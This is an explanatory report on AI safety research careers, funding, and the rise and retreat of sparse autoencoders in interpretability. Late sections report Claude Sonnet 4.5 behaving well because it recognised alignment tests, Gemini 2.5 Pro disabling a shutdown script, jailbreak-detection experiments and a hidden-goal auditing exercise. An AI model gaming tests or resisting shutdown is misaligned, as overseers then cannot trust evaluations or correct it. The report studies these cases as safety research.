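The policy researcher suspected that people also take up the companies' topics because they want to work there. MATS chooses both mentors and fellows, so the fellows' interests partly reflect its own choices. Another participant added that funding had favoured the kind of research the companies do, so applicants leaned towards it before MATS selected anyone.

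A Google DeepMind researcher defended the fellows. Nearly half of them worked on interpretability, and the companies had some of the best interpretability teams. Some alignment research also needs access to the most advanced models, and beginners can learn a lot from experienced colleagues. Evaluation organisations mainly hire people to do evaluations, and only 18% of the cohort worked on those.

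The MATS leader partly agreed with the critic. Fellows choosing between two useful jobs might compare pay and working conditions without considering how many others were making the same choice. As a result, people who all want to reduce AI risk can crowd into jobs at the same employers.

The careers survey can't show whether fellows chose their agenda or their preferred employer first, because they took it after choosing an agenda. To find out, MATS would have to ask applicants about their preferred employers before they saw the list of mentors. It could then check whether those who wanted to join a company had moved towards that company's topics by the time they applied.

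### Grants

Researchers without an employer depend on grants, and funders in the 2024 interviews had preferences similar to those of employers. Funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues that there were plenty of talented applicants, but they wanted more proposals on a relatively small number of promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Examples of the existing directions included those in Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals and the agendas of MATS mentors.

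Funders and MATS could reinforce each other's choices, because MATS considers what funders think when it picks mentors, and funders treat the mentors' agendas as a guide to what is promising. This directs money to good work if both have good judgement, but an applicant whose agenda they both overlook has few other people to ask for support.

In 2023, when MATS chose fellows for a four-month extension of the summer programme, it considered mentors' endorsements, grades for research plans and whether the fellow already had outside funding. According to Rocket and colleagues, outside funding mattered because it was an independent judgement of the research. So a proposal that won a grant could also help a fellow get the extension.

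The following winter, MATS designed its research-plan exercise around the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work. The fund supported 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to it for the extension. At the start, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about writing a proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Even so, more fellows named funding as an obstacle at the end than at the start.

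A researcher with a four-month grant soon has to apply again, and visible progress presumably helps. A leader of MATS thinks a Connector needs 12 to 24 months to develop, which would take three to six such grants in a row. If each application had the same 71% chance that the fellows had, a Connector would win three in a row 36% of the time and six in a row 13% of the time. Real applications aren't independent, since a funder who liked the first project may well renew it. But a Connector with little to show after four months could have a lower chance than 71%. One junior researcher has said publicly that they would have stopped rushing out papers sooner if not for short grants that called for visible progress.

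MATS extensions have since become longer. According to Kidd, by early 2026 about three-quarters of fellows stayed for another six months, and some for twelve. A year would cover the lower end of the time a Connector needs.

The number of grant-makers may matter as much as their taste. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, estimates that only a few dozen people worldwide make grants for AI safety. It concludes that they can't meet the field's needs and that many are quite junior. Grant-makers with little time and experience can more easily judge proposals that resemble work they have already funded.

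In the interview, Kidd argued that the field's central research bets are still its best ones and need more people, because they will yield "demonstrable results". He thinks a strong Iterator would do harm by dropping that work to try to invent a new paradigm. But he also thinks the field has concentrated too much on single agendas in the past, and he wants a broad portfolio in which some people, mainly experienced researchers, pursue new ideas. Demonstrable results are a good reason to fund an agenda if they indicate progress on safety, but a weaker one if they are simply easy to get.

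Funders have offered more variety since the 2024 interviews. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call covered 21 areas. Kidd praised the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, for recently backing many novel bets, including the fellowship formerly known as PIBBSS. The UK's Alignment Project also considered ideas from outside its own list, but it funded fewer than 8% of applications, so a newcomer with an unusual idea was still unlikely to get funding. How much this openness broadened the field's research depends on how many of the funded projects came from outside the list.

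## How did sparse autoencoders become so popular in 2023 and 2024?

Around the start of 2023, research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) consisted of a few interim reports. By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained SAEs on their own language models, and newcomers could download hundreds of SAEs for free. Researchers hoped the method would overcome an old obstacle in mechanistic interpretability, and it also suited short projects by people new to the field.

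### One neuron, many meanings

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through its layers. Researchers often can't work out what the model is doing by checking which texts activate each neuron, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

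The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts, or *features*, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a combination of neurons. These directions overlap, so one neuron takes part in many features. This does little harm if features are sparse, because overlapping features are then seldom active at the same time.

Anthropic's researchers first tried to train models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, single neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why using a model with one neuron that either fires or doesn't. The model reads text containing one of four equally likely things, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for the first thing, the model predicts perfectly in that case and otherwise guesses among three words, for an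 average loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.75 × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two things, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training a model to predict text therefore favors a neuron with two meanings. The researchers turned to separating the features after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An SAE takes an activation x from one place in a language model, and its *encoder* turns x into a list of feature activities f, usually much longer than x. Its *decoder* then rebuilds x from f. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version:

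f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Wᵀf

Each row of W is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Wx measures how strongly x points in each direction, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activity and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W and b to make this loss as small as possible:

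L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σfᵢ

The SAE's training loss adds the squared error of the reconstruction to a penalty on feature activity, with α setting the strength of the penalty. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so the SAE might find ones they had not thought of.

Suppose a model has two neurons and three features. Korean text has the direction (1, 0), HTTP requests have (0, 1) and citations have (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are −4, −4 and −0.1, and α is 0.2. When the model reads a citation, the activation is x = (3, 4).

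1. Wx is (3, 4, 5).
2. Adding the offsets gives (−1, 0, 4.9).
3. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so f = (0, 0, 4.9). Only the citation feature is active.
4. The reconstruction is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92).
5. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.98, so the loss is 0.99.

Other feature activities could also account for x, but they cost more.

| Feature activities | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
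|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text 3, HTTP requests 4 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Citations 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Citations 4.9 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Someone looking at the neurons would see both active and might conclude that the text was a web request in Korean. The sparsity penalty favours explaining the activation with one feature, the citation. This is usually right when features rarely occur together, but a real web request in Korean could produce the same activation, and the SAE would then wrongly activate its citation feature.

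The penalty also makes an activity of 4.9 score better than the correct value of 5. Several later designs avoid this shrinkage. One, called TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the encoder's k largest values. With k = 1 and no offsets, it would keep the 5 in this example and reconstruct x exactly.

Researchers then have to work out what each feature means. They read the texts that activate it most, or have a language model write a description and check how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

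### From a toy model to GPT-4

Cunningham and colleagues published their paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in September 2023. They worked at EleutherAI, Apollo Research and other small organisations, and the paper also lists MATS as an affiliation. They trained SAEs on two small public models, and the features scored as more interpretable than single neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last one.

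Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed on 4 October with a much more detailed study of a simpler model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features and closely examined one with 4,096. Nanda posted an open-source replication 19 days later, according to LessWrong's topic page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*.

By April 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had also made SAEs its priority. Its progress update that month named two main goals, scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. The update collected small findings, replications and negative results that were not substantial enough for a paper. For example, the team tested "ghost gradients", a method Anthropic had described in January for reviving features that have stopped activating. Ghost gradients did worse than the older method until the team modified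 them. Outsiders could follow this exchange of training methods between rival companies almost as it happened.

The main doubt was whether a method that worked on toy models would work on commercial ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) addressed this doubt on 21 May 2024 with SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, 256 times as many as the largest from the previous October. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others seemed to relate to deception, sycophancy, biological weapons and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into these features, since a model can have a feature for lying without telling lies.

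That week, Anthropic released *Golden Gate Claude*, a public version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic kept it online for 24 hours and said it wanted people to see what its interpretability work could do. Few results in alignment have been so easy for outsiders to appreciate. The demonstration showed that the feature affected the model's answers, but not that SAEs could make a model safer.

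In June, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using TopK, and found a way to keep most features alive. In Anthropic's largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they did not activate once in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with only 7% in OpenAI's. Although OpenAI's SAE was half the size, it therefore had more working features, about 15 million compared with about 12 million.

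Both companies had studied their own private models, so outsiders could not build directly on the results. Google DeepMind addressed this in August by releasing SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest. Training them took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. According to the paper, the computing power needed to train SAEs had been limiting research outside industry.

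### Two numbers to improve

An SAE researcher can measure progress with two numbers. The first, called L0, is the average number of features active on each token. Lower is better because a short list of features is easier to interpret. The second is how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations inside the model. A computer can calculate both without anyone judging what the features mean.

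Researchers have to consider loss and the number of active features together, since more active features generally make reconstruction easier. If design A raises the model's loss by 0.10 with 50 active features and design B raises it by 0.08, also with 50, B is better. If B needs 70 features to reach 0.08, the comparison is unclear, and the researcher has to train each design at several levels of sparsity and compare the curves. A design whose curve is lower at every level is enough of an improvement for a paper.

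Many such papers followed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies on language processing, describes seven designs that replace the original penalty or change how the SAE allocates its active features.

The people who promoted these numbers did not think they measured what mattered. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single reliable measure of quality and found none. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one feature at a time, yet explain nothing. Their own results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. When they put their largest SAE into GPT-4, it scored 98.2% on a common scale that compares it with deleting the activations. By their preferred measure, the resulting model was only as good as one trained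 with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

The numbers were still somewhat useful as a guide. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a lower training loss tended to have more interpretable features. Gao and colleagues checked whether their SAEs contained features for 61 known distinctions, such as the sentiment of a text, and larger SAEs generally did better. But Lieberum and colleagues reported that human raters found features from three competing designs about equally interpretable, even though one design was slightly better on the two numbers.

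Tests on artificial data can check the features directly, because the researchers know which ones they put in. In one experiment in Lamsiyah's survey, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 planted features when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody has a list of the true features for a real language model. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, improving the two numbers was the measured task, and finding the model's real concepts was the unmeasured one.

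### Cheap experiments and free tools

Unlike Gemma Scope, a useful SAE for a small model did not require a large company's budget. In early 2024, Bloom (2024) reported in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that training one with about 50,000 features took 20 hours on a single rented chip and might cost $10. A week later, training one with half as many features took three hours using better methods. Newcomers could also skip training because others kept releasing SAEs and software to study them.

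| Date | Release | What a newcomer could use |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Code for the experiments |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Pages for browsing features, and advice on training SAEs |
| October 2023 | Nanda's replication | Open-source training code |
| February 2024 | Bloom | 12 SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with code and a tutorial |
| March 2024 | Neuronpedia and SAE-Vis | A website for exploring features, and software for displaying them |
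| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | Code, SAEs for GPT-2 Small and a feature viewer |
| August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues | More than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a tutorial and an online demo |

SAE Lens (2024), a software library maintained by Bloom and David Chanin, put much of this in one place. Users could load existing SAEs, train their own, follow tutorials and ask for help in an online chat group. In the model of scientific races by Bergstrom and colleagues, this would count as making a race easier to enter.

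Newcomers also needed questions to work on, and senior researchers published long lists of them. In July 2024, Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, posted more than 45 project ideas. It credited most of them to the people who had proposed them and invited readers to get in touch. Many concerned SAEs, such as finding better ways to start their training or building public benchmarks to compare them. Apollo's researchers wrote that earlier lists, such as Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had been very useful to people entering the field, but that Nanda's was now out of date.

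Gemma Scope came with 25 open problems, also written by Nanda. Four were about whether SAEs could beat fair baselines on practical tasks, such as detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The other 21 were about understanding or improving SAEs, or using them to study how models work. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) provided another list, written by researchers from more than a dozen organisations.

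*What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that plentiful project ideas and introductory material were a key reason mechanistic interpretability as a whole became popular. It says newcomers had no comparable list for testing models' dangerous capabilities or studying deceptive models. This is one researcher's opinion, but it fits the timing, since the lists and tutorials already existed when SAEs arrived.

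### A short project from start to finish

Bloom's project is an example of what a fellow could do in a few weeks. Bloom, a former computational biologist, was in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, with Nanda and Conmy as mentors. He compared SAEs to DNA sequencing, which does not cure diseases itself but makes many other discoveries possible.

The model was GPT-2 Small, an old public model that interpretability researchers already knew well. Bloom trained one SAE for each of its 12 layers, on the running total of activity that the layers pass along. Each activation has 768 numbers, and each SAE had 32 times as many features, or about 25,000. The training data was 300 million tokens of web text.

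GPT-2 Small's normal loss is about 3.3. With activations reconstructed by the SAEs, it was between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer, and the average number of active features ranged from 12 to 71. Bloom looked at a sample of features and found some with clear meanings, including one for presidents and one for short phrases of thanks or apology. Bloom then published the results in an informal post, along with the SAEs, before analyzing the features extensively.

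A reader soon spotted a mistake in the code for ghost gradients. Bloom found that the trick had not been working as intended, but that the SAEs were still quite good, partly because smaller SAEs have fewer dead features anyway. The mistake had gone unnoticed because the SAEs scored well, and the reader was able to catch it because Bloom had published early. In the post, Bloom also suggested starter projects, such as finding features that tend to activate together or looking for cases where the standard displays of a feature are misleading.

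Another fellow could begin with Bloom's code and an idea for a new activation function, the part of the encoder that decides which features are active. Training the old and new designs at five levels of sparsity each would take ten three-hour runs, or $15 at Bloom's rate of about 50 cents an hour. The fellow would plot a curve for each design, compare random samples of their features and write up the result. If the new curve were lower, the project would have a clear finding well within three months, without having to show that the features help with any safety problem.

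A second group in the same MATS cohort worked in a similar way. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* took a method that had worked on a two-layer model and applied it to GPT-2 Small, with little trial and error. The group published the result as an interim report and released the SAEs. Repeating a method on a bigger model is a natural short project because researchers already know what success looks like.

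### How big was the wave?

Nobody seems to have published reliable figures for the number of SAE papers per year, their share of workshop papers or their citations. The closest is Lamsiyah's survey of 138 studies, with 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 up to mid-October. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a growth curve. They searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, and only in language processing and related areas. They also date each study by the version they cite, which is often a later conference paper. For example, the survey dates Cunningham's paper to 2024 and OpenAI's to 2025, a year after each first appeared.

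Counting preprints would cause a different error by omitting or misdating some SAE work. Anthropic published its most influential SAE papers on its own website, and the one by Templeton and colleagues reached arXiv only in May 2026, so a search for 2024 preprints would miss it. Many short projects, like Bloom's, appeared only as forum posts.

Headcounts don't help much either. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates the number of people working on sparse coding in 2025, but there is no matching figure for 2022 or 2023. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* has yearly figures, but only for mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

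The best evidence that SAEs became popular is what research teams prioritized and what insiders said. Templeton and colleagues called scaling SAEs a major priority of Anthropic's interpretability team, and Google DeepMind's team had made it one of two main goals. Nanda (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, described SAEs as "a big focus of recent mechanistic interpretability work". Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, recalls that researchers in the area were really excited in 2023 and even more so in 2024, before people began to say that SAEs don't work. These accounts come from people inside the agenda, who may overestimate how much attention the wider field was paying.

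## Why did Google DeepMind's team step back from sparse autoencoders in 2025?

In March 2025, seven months after releasing Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in an informal post focused on an experiment where SAEs did worse than a much simpler method. They said this result alone would not have changed their plans, but researchers had reported similar failures on other tasks over the previous six months.

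### Detecting harmful requests

The team had no list of true features to check its SAEs against, so it looked for a *downstream task*, a practical job that can be described without mentioning interpretability. It reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a model that only pretends to be aligned, they should already make something new possible. Even performing nearly as well as a simpler method would have been a good sign, provided the SAE worked differently.

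The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Users sometimes hide these requests in a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. The detector had to work on kinds of jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Researchers call this an *out-of-distribution* test.

The simple method was a *linear probe*. Researchers run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record its activations at one layer, and fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests. The SAE version used feature activities instead of raw activations, and it could use only a few features. The team expected this limit to help. A linear probe can rely on accidental differences between the two sets of training examples, such as punctuation, but a probe with only a few meaningful features should have to use the ones about harm.

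The model was Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples used four jailbreaks and included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking how many words a dangerous prompt contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

The team scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The detector ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1.

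The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution, where it got about one pair in a thousand wrong. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 SAE features fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks and datasets, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Still, SAE probes with five or more features often came close to the linear probe.

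Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on chatbot conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data to make the test fairer. This closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar examples but by 0.048 on out-of-distribution ones. The larger drop raised the number of wrongly ranked pairs from about 1 to about 50 in every 1,000.

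Smith and colleagues considered four explanations:

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test.
2. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts, but not cleanly.
3. Some of the necessary concepts may be missing from the SAEs altogether.
4. The SAEs may represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as the real signal.

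The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. The second and third would mean that better SAEs could still succeed, but the first might be a more basic problem with the method.

The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. When the team checked which features best separated the two sets of data, they found one that responded to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a detector could have done well just by looking for them. The team removed this and similar differences before training the probes. This made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited from the changes.

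### Probing, steering and unlearning

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to five standard methods improves classification. They used 113 datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on test data. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also didn't help on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

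In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the best SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the phrase was in French, because it responded to the English words rather than their meaning.

Anthropic researchers had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary probes at detecting requests about dangerous biology. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the ordinary probes were too weak a baseline. In their tests, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token, as Anthropic's had, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to use every token.

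Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the many papers improving reconstruction and sparsity did little for this practical task.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested both detection and *steering*, which means changing a model's activations to push its answers towards a concept, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. Its 500 concepts came from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope features. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

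| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
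| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It is very simple, though it needs some labelled examples, and it beat SAEs on both tests. Counting the words in a text, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914 at detection.

Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues blamed part of the SAEs' poor results on the automatic feature descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

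The earliest of these negative results was on *unlearning*, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. To rule out lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options.

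Setting a biology feature to zero had no noticeable effect, but setting it to a negative number whenever it became active worked. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, for example, the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. With 10 to 20 features, the method removed about as much knowledge as RMU, an existing technique that retrains part of the model, but it did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as geography. Its one apparent advantage was less harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text.

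These studies are not fully independent of the DeepMind experiment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on the probing study and Conmy on the unlearning study, and both studies came out of MATS. Only AxBench came from a separate group, at Stanford. But the researchers who overlapped had put a lot of work into SAEs and had no obvious reason to want them to fail. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the probing team admits "we really wanted SAEs to win" and recalls being fooled several times by promising early results that vanished against a stronger baseline.

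### What the team concluded

The team claimed that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. Smith and colleagues thought the field's large investment had made most sense when people hoped for such a transformation. With that hope fading, they speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They explicitly rejected the readings that SAEs were useless or that people should stop working on them.

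Smith and colleagues suspected that SAE research was crowded, in the sense used earlier, but did not estimate how many people should work on it.

Besides the failed tests, the team cited known defects in SAEs, such as features that fail to activate on some of the texts they should respond to. It also noted that the few successes against a fair baseline mostly came from narrow or artificial tasks, and argued that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were a big advance.

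The team advised people still working on SAEs to spend much less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on understanding and fixing known defects. It considered the Matryoshka SAE, a recent design, promising. The team itself planned to study how models differ, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

### Was it a fair test?

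Sam Marks, who had earlier used SAE features to remove bias from a classifier, argued that the experiment did not test what the team said it tested. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe using a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. For example, a perfect SAE could have a separate feature for each of a hundred kinds of harm. A probe limited to 20 features would miss many harmful requests, while a linear probe could draw on all hundred.

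Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for example by removing those that respond to something irrelevant. He also thought the result was bad news for interpretability in general. A linear probe used only as a detector doesn't explain anything, so its success suggests that people need explanations less often than they had thought.

A member of the team replied that harmful intent is exactly the kind of thing safety researchers want to detect. They said a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a clear gap meant SAEs had failed to find the right concept, whatever the reason. The post partly supports Marks's point, since the team wrote that it had become much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this test.

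Marks agreed that many people needed to revise their views substantially. They had hoped that SAEs would lead to a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, which safety researchers could then check for danger. Marks himself had always treated SAEs as a clever way of grouping activations.

Marks thought most of the value of interpretability lay in cases where nobody has data that isolate the problem. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on their gender. With SAE features, a researcher can remove the influence of gender without any examples labelled by gender. But someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which made Marks less confident that his method would succeed on harder problems.

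### Finding what nobody was looking for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers in the failed tests already knew which concept they were working with. They had to detect harmful intent, steer towards a named topic or remove knowledge of biology. In such cases, researchers can collect examples of the concept or ask the model. SAEs should have an advantage when researchers don't yet know which concepts matter.

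In one of their cases, researchers studied what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses held up better statistically than those from other methods, including asking a language model directly. In another case, Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. After the model finished a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active, so the model had planned its rhyme before starting the next line.

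Mistakes also matter less in this kind of work. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, researchers can check that in the data without using the SAE again, whereas a detector that relies on an unreliable feature will get things wrong.

The argument explains the pattern of results well, but simpler methods can sometimes make discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled, then found the same errors with an ordinary probe. They also noticed through SAE features that machine-written texts in another dataset tended to end in a full stop and human-written ones in a space, and a linear probe led to the same conclusion.

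Auditing is a similar case. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal for others to find. SAEs helped, but Marks, one of the researchers involved, later reported that searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

Garriga-Alonso called the change in mood an "overcorrection". He pointed out that researchers can still trace a model's reasoning through SAE features if they keep track of whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. When this remainder matters to an answer, they know the features don't explain the answer. He accepted that SAEs account for only about 80% of the variation in activations, and said they hadn't helped in his own research.

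He also discussed an awkward result by Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs and automatic descriptions seemed to work about as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one. He thought this mainly showed that the automatic descriptions were poor. However, he overstated the DeepMind decision. He wrote that the team was stopping work on SAEs, but it had said that it might return to them and would keep them as a tool.

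### Better results for steering

Other researchers looked for mistakes in the steering tests. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that some features respond reliably to a concept in the text the model reads, while others strongly affect what it writes. Only the second kind steers well, and a researcher who chooses features by the texts that activate them will often pick the first.

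In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced AxBench's automatic feature descriptions with topic tags that Stack Exchange users had given their own questions. They ran an SAE on posts from 11 of the site's forums and labeled each feature with the tag it predicted best. With these labels, SAE steering came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, far above the SAE score that Wu and colleagues had reported, but it was still worse than prompting.

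The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts, and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. They also kept only the features that best matched a tag. Prompting scored higher on their concepts too, possibly because the labels were simpler. Their strongest evidence is that the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed when they looked only at whether an answer included the concept. They describe steering as controlled damage to a model and think it is more useful in research than in products.

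Bad labels partly explain the AxBench result, but none of this evidence gives developers a reason to steer a model with an SAE instead of a prompt. The case for using SAEs in research is stronger.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team described a wider change over the previous year, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to pragmatic interpretability, which means using whatever method works on a given safety problem. It urged more researchers who shared its goals to make the same change.

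The team now judged that it had made serious tactical errors with SAEs in 2024. It had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity, and in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper it had learned little about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable account of any activation. It had learned much more from practical tests. The team recommended choosing a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that would show real progress towards the final goal. It also recommended trying simple methods such as prompts and probes first. It considered open-ended exploration fine, but thought researchers should pause after about two weeks to ask whether the work was productive.

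One of the team's examples came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour in alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations linked to this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAE features did no better than this simple steering method.

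Another example hardly involved interpretability tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like resistance to human control. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the team stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

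Critics of pragmatic interpretability worry that it will crowd out work on understanding models. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that rival methods avoid. If researchers judge it only by whether it outperforms those methods, the projects that score well will survive, whether or not they explain anything. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* questions how much the approach would contribute to alignment overall. Full understanding might one day let people verify that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, while pragmatic work might only make existing safety methods somewhat better.

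In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's SAE paper, defended the older goal of finding simple and accurate accounts of how networks compute. He thinks the field has made plenty of progress towards it, including through his own work on networks with sparse connections. Christopher Potts also remains ambitious about interpretability, although his group's work on AxBench produced evidence against SAEs. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems.

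The DeepMind team accepted that undirected, curiosity-driven research might produce the most important discoveries, and that some of the field should pursue it. But it thought that researchers' tastes already drew too many people to such work, so the next person should probably choose something more practical. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side has an important point and misses another. Neither side disputes that SAEs have fallen short of the hopes of 2023, but they disagree about whether the remedy is a better way to take networks apart or a less ambitious goal.

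### Sparse autoencoders since the decision

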